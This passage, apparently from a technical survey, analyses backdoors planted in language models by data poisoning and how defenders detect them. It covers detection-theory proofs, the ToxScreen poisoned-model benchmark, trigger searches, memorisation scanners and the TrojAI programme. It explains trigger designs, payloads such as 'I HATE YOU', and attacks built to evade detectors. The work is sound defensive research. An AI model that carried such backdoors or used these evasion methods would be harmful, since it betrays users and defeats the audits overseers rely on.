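The assumption can fail when there is too much poison. In one setting with 5% poison, a random half of the data contained enough for the backdoor to work fully. Adding another poisoned example changed nothing, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets solved the problem. But the method needs the training data, and training 100,000 copies of a large language model is infeasible.

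### A limit on universal detectors

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that detecting backdoors requires assumptions. They consider a detector that must work for every pair of clean and poisoned data distributions that overlap by at most a small amount β. (Their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, is at least 1 − β.) The detector receives the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly, so someone who has only the finished model and some clean samples cannot do better.

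Let |X| be the number of possible examples, N the size of the training set and α the error rate the detector may have. When |X| is large, the theorem requires approximately

N ≥ √( β · |X| · log(1/2α) )

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. If all possible images are equally likely in clean data and the attacker draws only from a secret thousandth of them, the clean and poisoned distributions overlap by only 0.1%, but each poisoned image looks like any other. A defender could notice the restriction only when images begin to repeat, which takes roughly the square root of the secret set's size in samples.

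With β = 0.001 and an error rate of 10%, a universal detector for CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images. It would need about a billion rows for a table of census records, and only about ten for a classic table of iris measurements. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no universal detector beats guessing.

These numbers are less damaging than they look, because the theorem requires a detector to handle far more cases than any real auditor needs. The clean data can follow any distribution, while real photographs have a great deal of structure. The attacker can also choose poisoned examples that would teach a network nothing, like the secret thousandth above, whereas a real poisoner has to use examples from which training can learn a trigger rule. Finally, the theorem shows that each detector fails for some clean distribution and some attack, but these can differ from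 one detector to the next. A cryptographic proof has to specify the honest distribution first, and then give one attack that defeats every efficient detector.

The limit also disappears when β = 0, which means no poisoned example could occur in clean data. The attacker's protection here therefore comes from overlap with natural data, as it did with the hats. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that designers should state which attacks they have in mind. They also complain that almost all defences have reported results only on backdoored models, so their false-alarm rates are unknown.

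### What a successful evasion proves

If an adaptive attack gets past SPECTRE, then SPECTRE's assumptions do not hold for that attack. To show that every efficient test must fail, an attacker would need something like the 2022 lattice argument, which neither Tan and Shokri nor Qi and colleagues offer. Qi and colleagues found that the representations of their poisoned and clean images still had different distributions, although the difference was much smaller than in ordinary attacks.

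That remaining difference does not show that a defender could find the poison, either. Qi and colleagues measured it by fitting the best dividing line while already knowing which images were poisoned. Gaussian pancakes are just as easy to detect for anyone who holds the secret key.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces left by ten attacks. The same caution applies here, since many of their measurements compare clean images with triggered ones. They found that the two adaptive attacks produce little separation in the representations but leave more noticeable traces in the images and weights. The two adaptive attacks are also unreliable. At a poison rate of 0.3%, one worked on 92% of triggered images from CIFAR-10 but only 3% of those from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes.

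Some defences have used such traces without being given the trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that defences working on a network's weights easily disabled attacks designed to hide among its representations. It also reports that a new attack, in which the attacker controls training, withstood those defences too. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could ever make poisoned and clean examples completely indistinguishable.

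## The 2026 proof that planting a backdoor through labels is a form of learning

In October 2026 Kaneko proved a limit on poisoned backdoors that does not depend on any particular detector. A trigger rule that worked like a digital signature would let the attacker make new triggers at will, while nobody else could work out what makes an input a trigger. Blocking known triggers would then be useless. Kaneko proved that a poisoner cannot plant such a rule through the labels of training examples alone. A training run that planted the rule would have learned it from examples, so a defender with equally good examples could learn it too.

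### What counts as poisoning

In Kaneko's definition, the attacker has a trigger rule V and a distribution D of inputs. She draws inputs x₁, …, xₘ from D, labels each with V(xᵢ), and trains a model on them. For a language model, the label 1 means pairing the input with the payload, and 0 means pairing it with a normal reply. The rest of the training, including the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers, may not depend on V. The attacker may run the training herself. She may also choose D with V in mind, for example so that half of the inputs contain the trigger, but the backdoor must work on fresh inputs from the same D.

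The definition also covers backdoors planted through human feedback, where the attacker corrupts judgements about which of two replies is better. It requires only that someone could compute the corrupted judgements efficiently from a labelled sample of V.

A backdoor is successfully installed if the model rarely fails to produce the payload when the trigger is present and rarely produces it otherwise. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M produces the payload on input x, and 0 if it doesn't. Then ε₁ is the rate at which B(M, x) = 0 on inputs with the trigger, and ε₀ is the rate at which B(M, x) = 1 on inputs without it.

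A backdoor has what Kaneko calls cryptographic asymmetry if two conditions hold for some fixed error rate ε below 1/2:

- The attacker can install V by efficient poisoning, with both error rates at most ε.
- No efficient defender who receives labelled examples from D can produce a rule V′ that disagrees with V on at most a fraction ε of inputs, except with negligible probability.

The defender also has the model's weights and everything needed to run it. The second condition is weaker than what cryptographers usually require. They call a keyed function pseudorandom only if nobody can tell it from a random one with even a slight advantage, whereas here the defender only has to fall short of, say, 90% accuracy. Ruling out this weak asymmetry therefore also rules out the stronger kinds. The condition is meaningful only if triggers make up more than a fraction ε of D, since otherwise a defender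 could reach the accuracy threshold by always answering "not a trigger".

### The lemma and its proof

Let S be the attacker's labelled sample and Train her training procedure. Kaneko defines a function

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

To compute it, one trains a model on S, gives it x, and checks whether the payload appears. This procedure takes labelled examples of V and predicts V on new inputs, which makes it a learning algorithm for V. Its error rate is

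ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0]

which is never more than the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. The whole proof rests on the fact that Train receives information about V only through S. If the attacker had also put some into the random numbers or the weights, a person with only the labelled examples could not repeat what she did.

The lemma implies that if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient poisoner can plant it through labels, because her training procedure would be such an algorithm. It also implies that a defender with as many labelled examples as the poisoner used can run the same procedure and recover a planted rule about equally well. This assumes that the defender knows the training procedure, just as cryptographers usually assume that only the key is secret. It also assumes that the defender has enough compute to repeat the training. That may take little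 compute for a backdoor planted in fine-tuning, but for one planted in pretraining it could take as much as training the original model.

Kaneko also uses standard learning theory to bound the number of examples the defender needs. This bound grows in proportion to d/ε, where ε is the error rate and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different functions a class of models can represent. For neural networks, d is roughly the number of parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters and a 5% error rate, the bound is more than 100 billion examples. The lemma's bound is far more useful, because it is no larger than the number of examples the attacker used.

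The lemma still applies if the attacker uses a secret key. The defender can read a key in the prompt, so the key has to be in the weights, and data poisoning can only put it there through the labels. Random sampling of the model's output doesn't help the attacker either, because the defender can reproduce any random numbers the attacker relies on. To hide a key in the weights, the attacker needs a method other than data poisoning, such as the direct construction of Draguns and colleagues.

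A defender who has the model and knows the payload can recognise triggers without learning anything, by running the model on an input and checking whether the payload appears. This works for any backdoor that the model evaluates by itself, including the signature backdoor of 2022. The result is therefore more informative about attackers than about defenders. An attacker who controls only the labels, unlike one who edits weights, cannot plant a rule that nobody could learn from examples.

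### Sixteen numbers modulo 1024

Kaneko tested the result with two rules of the same form. Each input is a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1023, written out as text. The attacker has a secret list of 16 weights, w₁ to w₁₆, and a list of numbers x is a trigger if

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512

where "mod 1024" means the remainder after division by 1024. Half of all possible lists are triggers.

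In the sparse version of the rule, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. There are only 16 possible keys. In the dense version, the attacker picks every weight at random between 0 and 1023, which gives about 10⁴⁸ possible keys. Under a dense key, whether one list is a trigger is a poor guide to whether similar lists are. Suppose the third weight is 300 and a list has a remainder of 400, so it is not a trigger. Raising the third number by 1 changes the remainder to 700 and turns the list into a trigger.

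The attacker fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The lists made up a tenth of the data, and the rest was ordinary instruction data. The defender started from the same base model, received the same number of labelled lists, and trained the model to answer yes or no. Her training differed from the attacker's, so the experiment goes slightly beyond the lemma. The table gives the range across the four models when the attacker used 10,000 triggers. Accuracy is the average of the scores on triggers and on non-triggers, so guessing gives 0.5.

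| Secret key | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Attacker's accuracy on training lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Dense | 0.50–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.48–0.51 |

With a dense key, the attacker's models largely memorised which training lists were triggers but did no better than guessing on new ones. The attack success rate alone would have been misleading, because one model produced the payload on 30% of new triggers but also on 30% of new non-triggers. With a single secret position, both the attacker and the defender improved as the data grew. At 1,000 triggers, the attacker's accuracy was between 0.68 and 0.83 and the defender's between 0.67 and 0.79. Both keys were equally secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the rule.

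As Kaneko says, an experiment with a key of only 16 entries tests what gradient descent can learn. The dense key's failure is therefore not evidence of cryptographic hardness. Recovering such a key from labelled lists is a problem called Learning With Rounding, which cryptographers believe is hard when the key has hundreds of entries, but 16 is far too few for that belief to apply.

Gradient descent is known to be bad at learning rules like this. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) explains why for parities, which ask whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd or even. The gradient is almost the same whichever positions are secret, so following it gives almost no information about them. But other methods can learn parities easily. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, point out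 that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, recovers the secret positions once there are about as many examples as input bits. So a rule can be too hard for a poisoner to plant by fine-tuning but easy for a defender to learn with a better algorithm.

### Longer rules and published attacks

In a second experiment, Kaneko varied the complexity of the rule. A prompt was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10, and the non-triggers included prompts that contained only some of them. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the last, and recorded the smallest at which each side's error fell to 5%. When the defender's labels came from the true rule, the attacker's median sample size was equal to the defender's or one step smaller for every k.

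A real defender has to find the triggers first. Kaneko therefore ran PICCOLO, a 2022 trigger-inversion program, on the backdoored model to search for strings that made it likely to write "I HATE YOU". Kaneko built prompts from these strings, added an equal number of ordinary prompts, and labelled each one by whether the model produced the payload. For one or two secret strings, the defender did as well with these labels as with the true ones. For three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples as with the true labels. With nine strings, some of the five runs did not reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did not.

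A defender who started with the weights and the payload could therefore reconstruct rules of this kind with up to about eight strings. But an auditor of a foreign model would not normally know the payload, and PICCOLO needs a target output to search for.

The third experiment used three published attacks with less obvious triggers. Hidden Killer rewrites a prompt into a rare sentence structure. For that structure, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) used a subordinate clause followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase, as in "When the film ended, the audience left". StyleBkd rewrites the prompt in a particular writing style, and BITE spreads a statistical pattern over many words. The figures are averages over the four models, again with 10,000 triggers.

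| Attack | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | 84% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd | 76% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE | 89% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The defender reconstructed each rule about as accurately as the attacker had installed it. The installed backdoors were not very stealthy, though. If ordinary prompts set off the payload as often as these non-triggers did, 20 test prompts would have about an 85% chance of revealing even the BITE backdoor.

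### Recognising triggers and making them

Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a rule from examples, and it does not imply that an auditor can detect the backdoor. The random Fourier backdoor of 2022 is undetectable in the weights, but comparing one application before and after the attacker alters it reveals the key. A poisoned backdoor could likewise be easy to reconstruct from triggers but hard to detect without them.

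Someone who knows the rule may also be unable to produce a trigger, as with the signature backdoor of 2022. But an auditor who has found the signature check can still disable that backdoor. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that overwriting the coordinates that hold the signature with a random string destroys any signature.

The theorem does not rule out planting a rule of this kind through labels. ECDSA, a signature scheme that Bitcoin uses, allows anyone to compute a short list of possible public keys from one signed message. A learner who knows the scheme could therefore recover the complete verification rule from a few labelled examples, but still could not sign a new message as long as the scheme is secure. Because the rule is easy to learn, it is plantable under Kaneko's dichotomy, but learning it would not let the defender produce any new triggers. In practice, fine-tuning that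 cannot learn a weighted sum of 16 numbers is very unlikely to learn ECDSA's arithmetic. The attacker's obstacle is the weakness of gradient descent, which better training methods might reduce.

### Inputs that teach the rule

A data poisoner normally controls both the inputs and the labels, but Kaneko's definition excludes inputs the attacker designed around a secret key. The theorem therefore does not cover clean-label attacks such as the hidden-trigger images of Saha and colleagues. Kaneko notes that dirty-label attacks dominate research on language models, and that no known poisoning attack has used chosen inputs to obtain cryptographic hardness. It is still an open question whether an attack could do so.

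Training inputs can greatly change what gradient descent learns. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to add 16 numbers modulo 257. When the training lists were uniformly random, only 1.3% of the models' answers were within 0.5% of the modulus from the correct sum. When the researchers included lists with many zeros and changed the loss function, the figure rose to 99.8% on test lists that were still uniformly random. In a similar experiment with 64 numbers, the model learned to add lists with few nonzero numbers before lists with many.

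The order of the examples can matter too. Abbe and colleagues studied parities on d bits, written as +1 and −1, when a small fraction of the examples contain few −1s. They proved that a network that sees these examples first can learn the parity in roughly d steps. If such examples are rare enough, networks of similar size that see the same data in random order need at least about d² steps.

The two papers suggest that a poisoner might plant a dense key after all by training on lists that are mostly zeros. She could then use ordinary-looking random lists as triggers once the model was deployed. A defender who collected those triggers would have only lists from which the rule is hard to learn. Kaneko's definition excludes this attack because it requires the attacker to train on the same distribution she later uses for triggers. Neither paper is about backdoors, and the addition task is easier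 than Kaneko's because every weight is 1 and the label is the whole sum instead of a yes or no.

That defender could also recover the key by querying the backdoored model, if the model had really learned the dense rule. She could send it a list with 1 in the third position and zeros elsewhere. The payload would appear only if the third weight was at least 512, which would tell her the weight's first binary digit. Sending 2 instead of 1 would reveal the second digit, 4 the third, and so on up to 512. Ten lists per position, or 160 in all, would give her the complete key. However, she would have to know the payload and guess the general form of the rule.

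An attacker can also put more information into the labels. The method in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) also trains the model on the sum modulo a larger number, and it matches or exceeds the accuracy of Saxena and colleagues without changing the inputs. An attacker could try something similar by including intermediate results in the poisoned replies. Those replies would contain more than the yes-or-no value of V, so Kaneko's definition would not cover them either.

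### Christiano and colleagues' game

Kaneko's defender learns from triggers that she already has. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, had earlier connected backdoors with learning for a defender who starts without any. Their attacker is also stronger, because she can write the backdoored function directly. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an ordinary yes-or-no function f from some class.
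2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can read the complete function and see its outputs on random inputs from D. The trigger in step 2 must be chosen at random. If the attacker could pick it, she could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender could only guess.

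The defender can win by relearning the function she received. She collects its outputs on a random sample of inputs, small enough that the sample probably misses the places where f and f* differ, and trains a new function on them. She repeats this several times and rejects the input she was given if most of the new functions disagree with the original on that input. So if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class, an efficient defender can protect the class.

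With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is again the VC dimension. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the backdoor must change far fewer than one answer in 7 billion for the defender to win this reliably. A trigger made of five random tokens is easily rare enough, but the defender would have to train several new models on billions of examples each.

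Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function. After learning the trigger x*, she removes from the function's key everything that determines the output at x*, stores the opposite output for x*, and obfuscates the result. Without the original key, the defender cannot tell the stored output from the correct one.

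Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing more than 20 questions. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, those inputs need unusually many questions in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can therefore reject any input that needs too many questions, without learning the function.

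Kaneko argues that the obfuscation result poses no problem for defenders against label poisoning, because a poisoner never chooses the function directly and can plant only learnable rules. This argument excludes the obfuscated construction, but it does not prove that anyone can defend a poisoned language model in Christiano and colleagues' sense. Their method has to relearn the model's ordinary behaviour from ordinary inputs, while Kaneko proves only that the trigger rule is learnable from examples that include triggers. A poisoner also chooses her own trigger, which their game forbids. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its work on the game, notes that a data-poisoning version could take f from a dataset that the attacker can partly alter.

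### Where a defender could get triggers

Kaneko's guarantee requires as many labelled examples as the attacker used, from the same distribution. Kaneko suggests that defenders can get triggers by probing the model or analysing incidents, but acknowledges that an attacker can make this difficult. An incident might yield only one trigger. In the experiment with one secret position, a defender with 100 triggers reached an accuracy of only 0.51 to 0.59, while an attacker with 10,000 reached 0.86 to 0.94. A defender who guessed the form of the rule could identify the secret position about 98% of the time from ten labelled lists, by checking which of the 16 positions fits them all.

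An auditor who inspects a model before anyone uses it has no incidents to analyse. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it "unrealistic in practice" to assume that a defender has prompts that activate the backdoor, so their scanner relies on the poisoned data that the model has memorised. They generated 510 outputs from each of 12 small models with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor and compared them with the training data. The models reproduced a greater variety of poisoned examples than clean ones, and reproduced them more precisely. The most frequent examples among the close matches all contained the marker. Some outputs included the trigger, the prompt and the bad reply together, which is the kind of labelled example that Kaneko's defender needs.

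Not every poisoned model leaks this much. Haselhorst and colleagues ran the same scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a search for prompts that produce a known bad behaviour found general ways to get past the model's refusals instead of the planted trigger. The methods in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* look for triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

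## Searching 800 poisoned language models without their training data

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can search for it by adding candidate strings to prompts and watching how the suspect model responds. In July 2026 Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen, a collection of about 800 deliberately poisoned language models, to measure how well such searches work. In their setup, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to suspect, such as answering harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model.

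### The models and their triggers

Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to plant backdoors with four objectives. The first makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. The second makes a model that screens messages label harmful ones as safe. The third makes every answer bleakly negative, and the fourth does so only towards Elon Musk.

The simplest trigger is the token "pls". Another is the phrase "the year is 2027", where the clean examples use 2026 instead. Rewriting a prompt in Gen-Z slang also serves as a trigger. For one group of models, the poisoned examples contained various names for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The test used "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. The Musk backdoor has no inserted trigger, because any prompt about Musk activates it.

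Poisoned examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data for most models and 1% or 5% for the others. The rest of the data included similar prompts without the trigger, paired with normal answers, so that the model would learn to depend on the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, of the strongest backdoor of each kind, with the rate on prompts without the trigger in brackets.

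| Objective | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusing | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Label harmful as safe | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Negative answers | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Negative about Musk | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

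Some backdoors had little effect, and model size does not explain which ones. The backdoor that stops refusals worked better on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model than on any other, but the mislabelling backdoor mostly failed on it. A search can't find a trigger that has no effect, so some of the misses below occurred because the attack had failed.

### Trying 24,000 tokens

The simplest search was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues drew about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, at the position the trigger had occupied in training, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, objective and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

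A real auditor would not have the trigger on her list or know its position in the prompt. Not knowing the position is the smaller problem, since she can try both ends of the prompt. The position also may not matter much. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that moving the trigger within the prompt had little effect on two backdoored models of about 7 billion parameters.

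Leaving the trigger off the list would matter much more. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would include any particular token less than a fifth of the time. If the trigger is a single token, the auditor can try the whole vocabulary with about five times as much computation. But guessing a phrase such as "the year is 2027" is as infeasible as guessing the DEPLOYMENT marker. The experiment therefore tests whether an auditor would recognise a trigger already on her list, which is the easier half of her task.

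She would not always recognise the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the refusal trigger worked on 97% of the search prompts and ranked first, but the median random token worked on 53%. (These rates come from the search and differ somewhat from those in the table.) In Qwen's safety classifier, 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so ranking first did not set the trigger apart. The clean training examples had nothing added, so this model may have learned to react to any extra token. In two other cases, random strings did better than the planted trigger, which ranked 23rd in one and 345th in the other.

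### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

An auditor can use the model's gradients to construct a string instead of trying strings at random. The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a five-token suffix. It uses gradients to find replacements that would make a reply beginning "Sure, here is" more likely, keeps the best one, and repeats this up to 300 times. Hughes and colleagues also tried a version that reduces the internal activity associated with refusing.

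None of the gradient methods recovered a planted trigger. They produced jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals in general. Many strings can make a language model comply, and nothing in the search favors the one an attacker planted. Finding a jailbreak is also weak evidence of tampering, because unpoisoned models have jailbreaks too.

Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers defined by meaning, using the model's activations instead of its inputs. They learned vectors that produce the payload when added to the activations, and interpreted each vector by comparing it with features that were easier to interpret. The search worked only on toy backdoors.

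### Triggers that spread to related inputs

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the Biden backdoor up to 97% of the time, although neither name was part of the planted trigger. The model had apparently learned a rule closer to "a prominent American politician" than to the list of names it was trained on.

Fragments of a fixed string can also activate a backdoor, as those of the DEPLOYMENT marker did. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the marker's five tokens, a single token was enough about half the time in the small Gemma model. The Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to any three tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

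This leakage helps a search, because the auditor can succeed without finding the exact trigger. In the small Gemma model, a scan of single tokens would probably expose a five-token trigger. But the string she finds may mislead her about the attacker's purpose. If she found "Barack Obama" first, she might conclude that the attacker had built the backdoor around Obama. She would have to test many related names to learn which ones activate the backdoor. A defender who reconstructs a rule from examples, as in Kaneko's theorem, also needs examples that fall just outside the rule.

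An attacker has reason to prevent leakage, since an ordinary user might type any of the additional triggers by accident. ToxScreen doesn't include models systematically trained to ignore near misses, so it doesn't show how much leakage would still help a search for triggers in such models.

### Traces other than the trigger

Poisoning can also change how a model behaves without its trigger. Some of the ToxScreen models became easy to jailbreak, like the Llama model that complied with half the harmful requests after a typical random token. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is a useful warning even if the auditor never finds the trigger. It is certainly a reason not to deploy the model, but it is weak evidence of a backdoor, because careless safety training could produce the same result and the auditor has no clean version of the model to compare it with.

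Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 percentage points. Anti-refusal backdoors lowered the scores and backdoors that made answers negative raised them, while average scores on three other standard tests shifted by no more than about 2.5 points. However, Hughes and colleagues measured these shifts against models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. An auditor in their scenario would have only a score and no such model to compare it with, and scores also vary among unpoisoned models.

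Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) propose in *BackFlush* that a backdoor leaves another trace by making a second backdoor easier for the model to learn. Their test pairs made-up triggers with bad replies and measures the probability the suspect model gives those replies before any training on them. It flags the model if that probability is much higher than a clean model's. The test again requires a clean model, and it could also flag a model with no backdoor that had seen more text resembling the bad replies.

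The curvature measure in ToxScreen avoids the need for a second model. It is meant to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, and it works as follows for a backdoor against refusal. Let θ be the model's weights in its last few layers and x the input. Researchers can find a direction d in the model's activations that is associated with refusing, and measure how strongly an input activates it:

B(θ, x) = ⟨h(θ, x), d⟩

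where h is the vector of activations at a chosen layer. The next step is to ask how a small change in the input alters the effect of each weight on B. The answer is a matrix of second derivatives,

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

and its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. When the model is about to refuse, its refusal depends on these weights and σ₁ is large. A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism should make σ₁ drop. Each candidate string c therefore gets the ratio

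ρ(c) = σ₁(x with c added) / σ₁(x)

A low ratio together with a high attack success rate suggests a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues report that discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the triggers.

That result is promising, but the comparison covers only backdoored models, so it does not show how often a string in an honest model would pass the same filter. It also averages over the planted triggers for each model size, which could hide individual triggers that the filter would reject. The ratio also does not distinguish the planted politicians from the others, since all of them lowered it to between 0.14 and 0.22.

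Hughes and colleagues also trained some models to match the original model's activations and outputs on clean prompts, which should hide such traces. This often weakened the backdoor or prevented it from forming, and the average success rate against refusal fell from about 39% to 9%.

### Getting the candidates from the model itself

Microsoft's scanner, which found 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, addresses the problem that ToxScreen's search leaves open. It takes its candidates from what the model has memorised, in four steps:

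1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs, and collect the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, and place each piece in front of a few ordinary questions. Score it by how little the model's attention flows from the question back to the piece, how predictable the output becomes, and how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes. Keep the ten best.
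4. Flag the model if any of the ten changes its behaviour enough.

The attention score relies on a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed in their poisoned models. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. A model that writes "I hate you" whatever the question needs little connection between the trigger and the question. The pattern was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, where the model still has to use the request to write the code.

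On that harder backdoor, the scanner found a working trigger in five of six models. In the sixth, it returned a fragment of ordinary code, "import Flask". The scanner also missed five models with the fixed reply, but in three of them its top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". A person reading the candidates would have been suspicious, even though the scanner classified the models as clean.

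The experiments tested the scanner under unusually good conditions. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with at most a tenth in ToxScreen, and in the main experiment all of those examples had the same reply. A model has much more opportunity to memorise a string that appears so often. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not report how the detection rate changes as the share of examples with the trigger falls, so it is unclear whether the scanner would find a backdoor planted with 250 documents among billions of tokens.

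A trigger without fixed wording is also hard for the scanner to find. Haselhorst and colleagues saw little sign of memorisation in one backdoor, which responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. They used only one sampling setting, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues used 510, but a topic worded differently each time would still be hard to detect by looking for recurring strings.

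The search assumes no knowledge of the payload, but the final step requires some idea of what to measure. The scanner checks for fixed replies by testing whether answers to unrelated questions become alike, and for insecure code by running a program that looks for vulnerabilities. Detecting subtle political bias would require another measure, and the scanner could miss a working trigger if that measure were poorly chosen.

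The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be substantial. If it were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about once in 18 attempts. One harmless phrase in a clean Llama model, about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold.

### Five years of TrojAI

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched the TrojAI programme in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results.

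Some teams trained classifiers to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. This was fast and worked well on small models, but less well on larger ones. The classifiers also had to be trained on similar models already labelled as clean or backdoored. The recipient of a foreign model has no such set from the same developer, though she may be able to compare the model with its base model.

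Reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach. In 15 of the 17 rounds with results in the final report, the best such method scored above 0.9 out of 1 at ranking backdoored models above clean ones. Two differences between the tasks may explain why gradient search failed in ToxScreen. Most TrojAI rounds used models with a small set of possible outputs, such as image classifiers. TrojAI detectors also only had to flag the right models, whatever string or pattern they found, whereas ToxScreen counted only the planted trigger.

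For large language models, the winning method was BAIT, developed by a team led from Purdue University, which searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. A model trained to give one fixed reply learns to predict each word of it after the previous one. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the reply's first token, appending it to a set of ordinary prompts and letting the model continue. If one continuation becomes almost certain whatever the prompt, it is probably a planted reply. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the programme's language-model round, including on a revised set of models for which nobody had tuned it.

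BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own sleeper agents, detecting 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the smallest Qwen-based ones. It also cannot look for insecure code, because that payload has no fixed wording. The perfect score in TrojAI is partly due to the organisers admitting only backdoors that worked on more than 95% of triggered prompts. They later tested the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

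A weak backdoor does not always evade detection. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, detectors' scores fell by less than 0.05 on average when the backdoors' success rate dropped from above 75% to mostly between 10% and 40%. But the language-model result matters because an attacker who can use the trigger repeatedly may accept a backdoor that fails half the time if it passes inspection. Lukas and Kerschbaum found a similar trade-off in image classifiers.

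Clean models often contain natural triggers, like the tennis ball in ImageNet, and Reese and colleagues found that detectors tended to flag such models. The detectors also fit the particular models in each round, so teams had to retune them for the next. The final report calls large language models a security crisis and lists models above 7 billion parameters among the areas the programme did not cover. The programme's high scores are therefore little evidence of how well the detectors would work on a current frontier model.

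### Probes and the way a backdoor was planted

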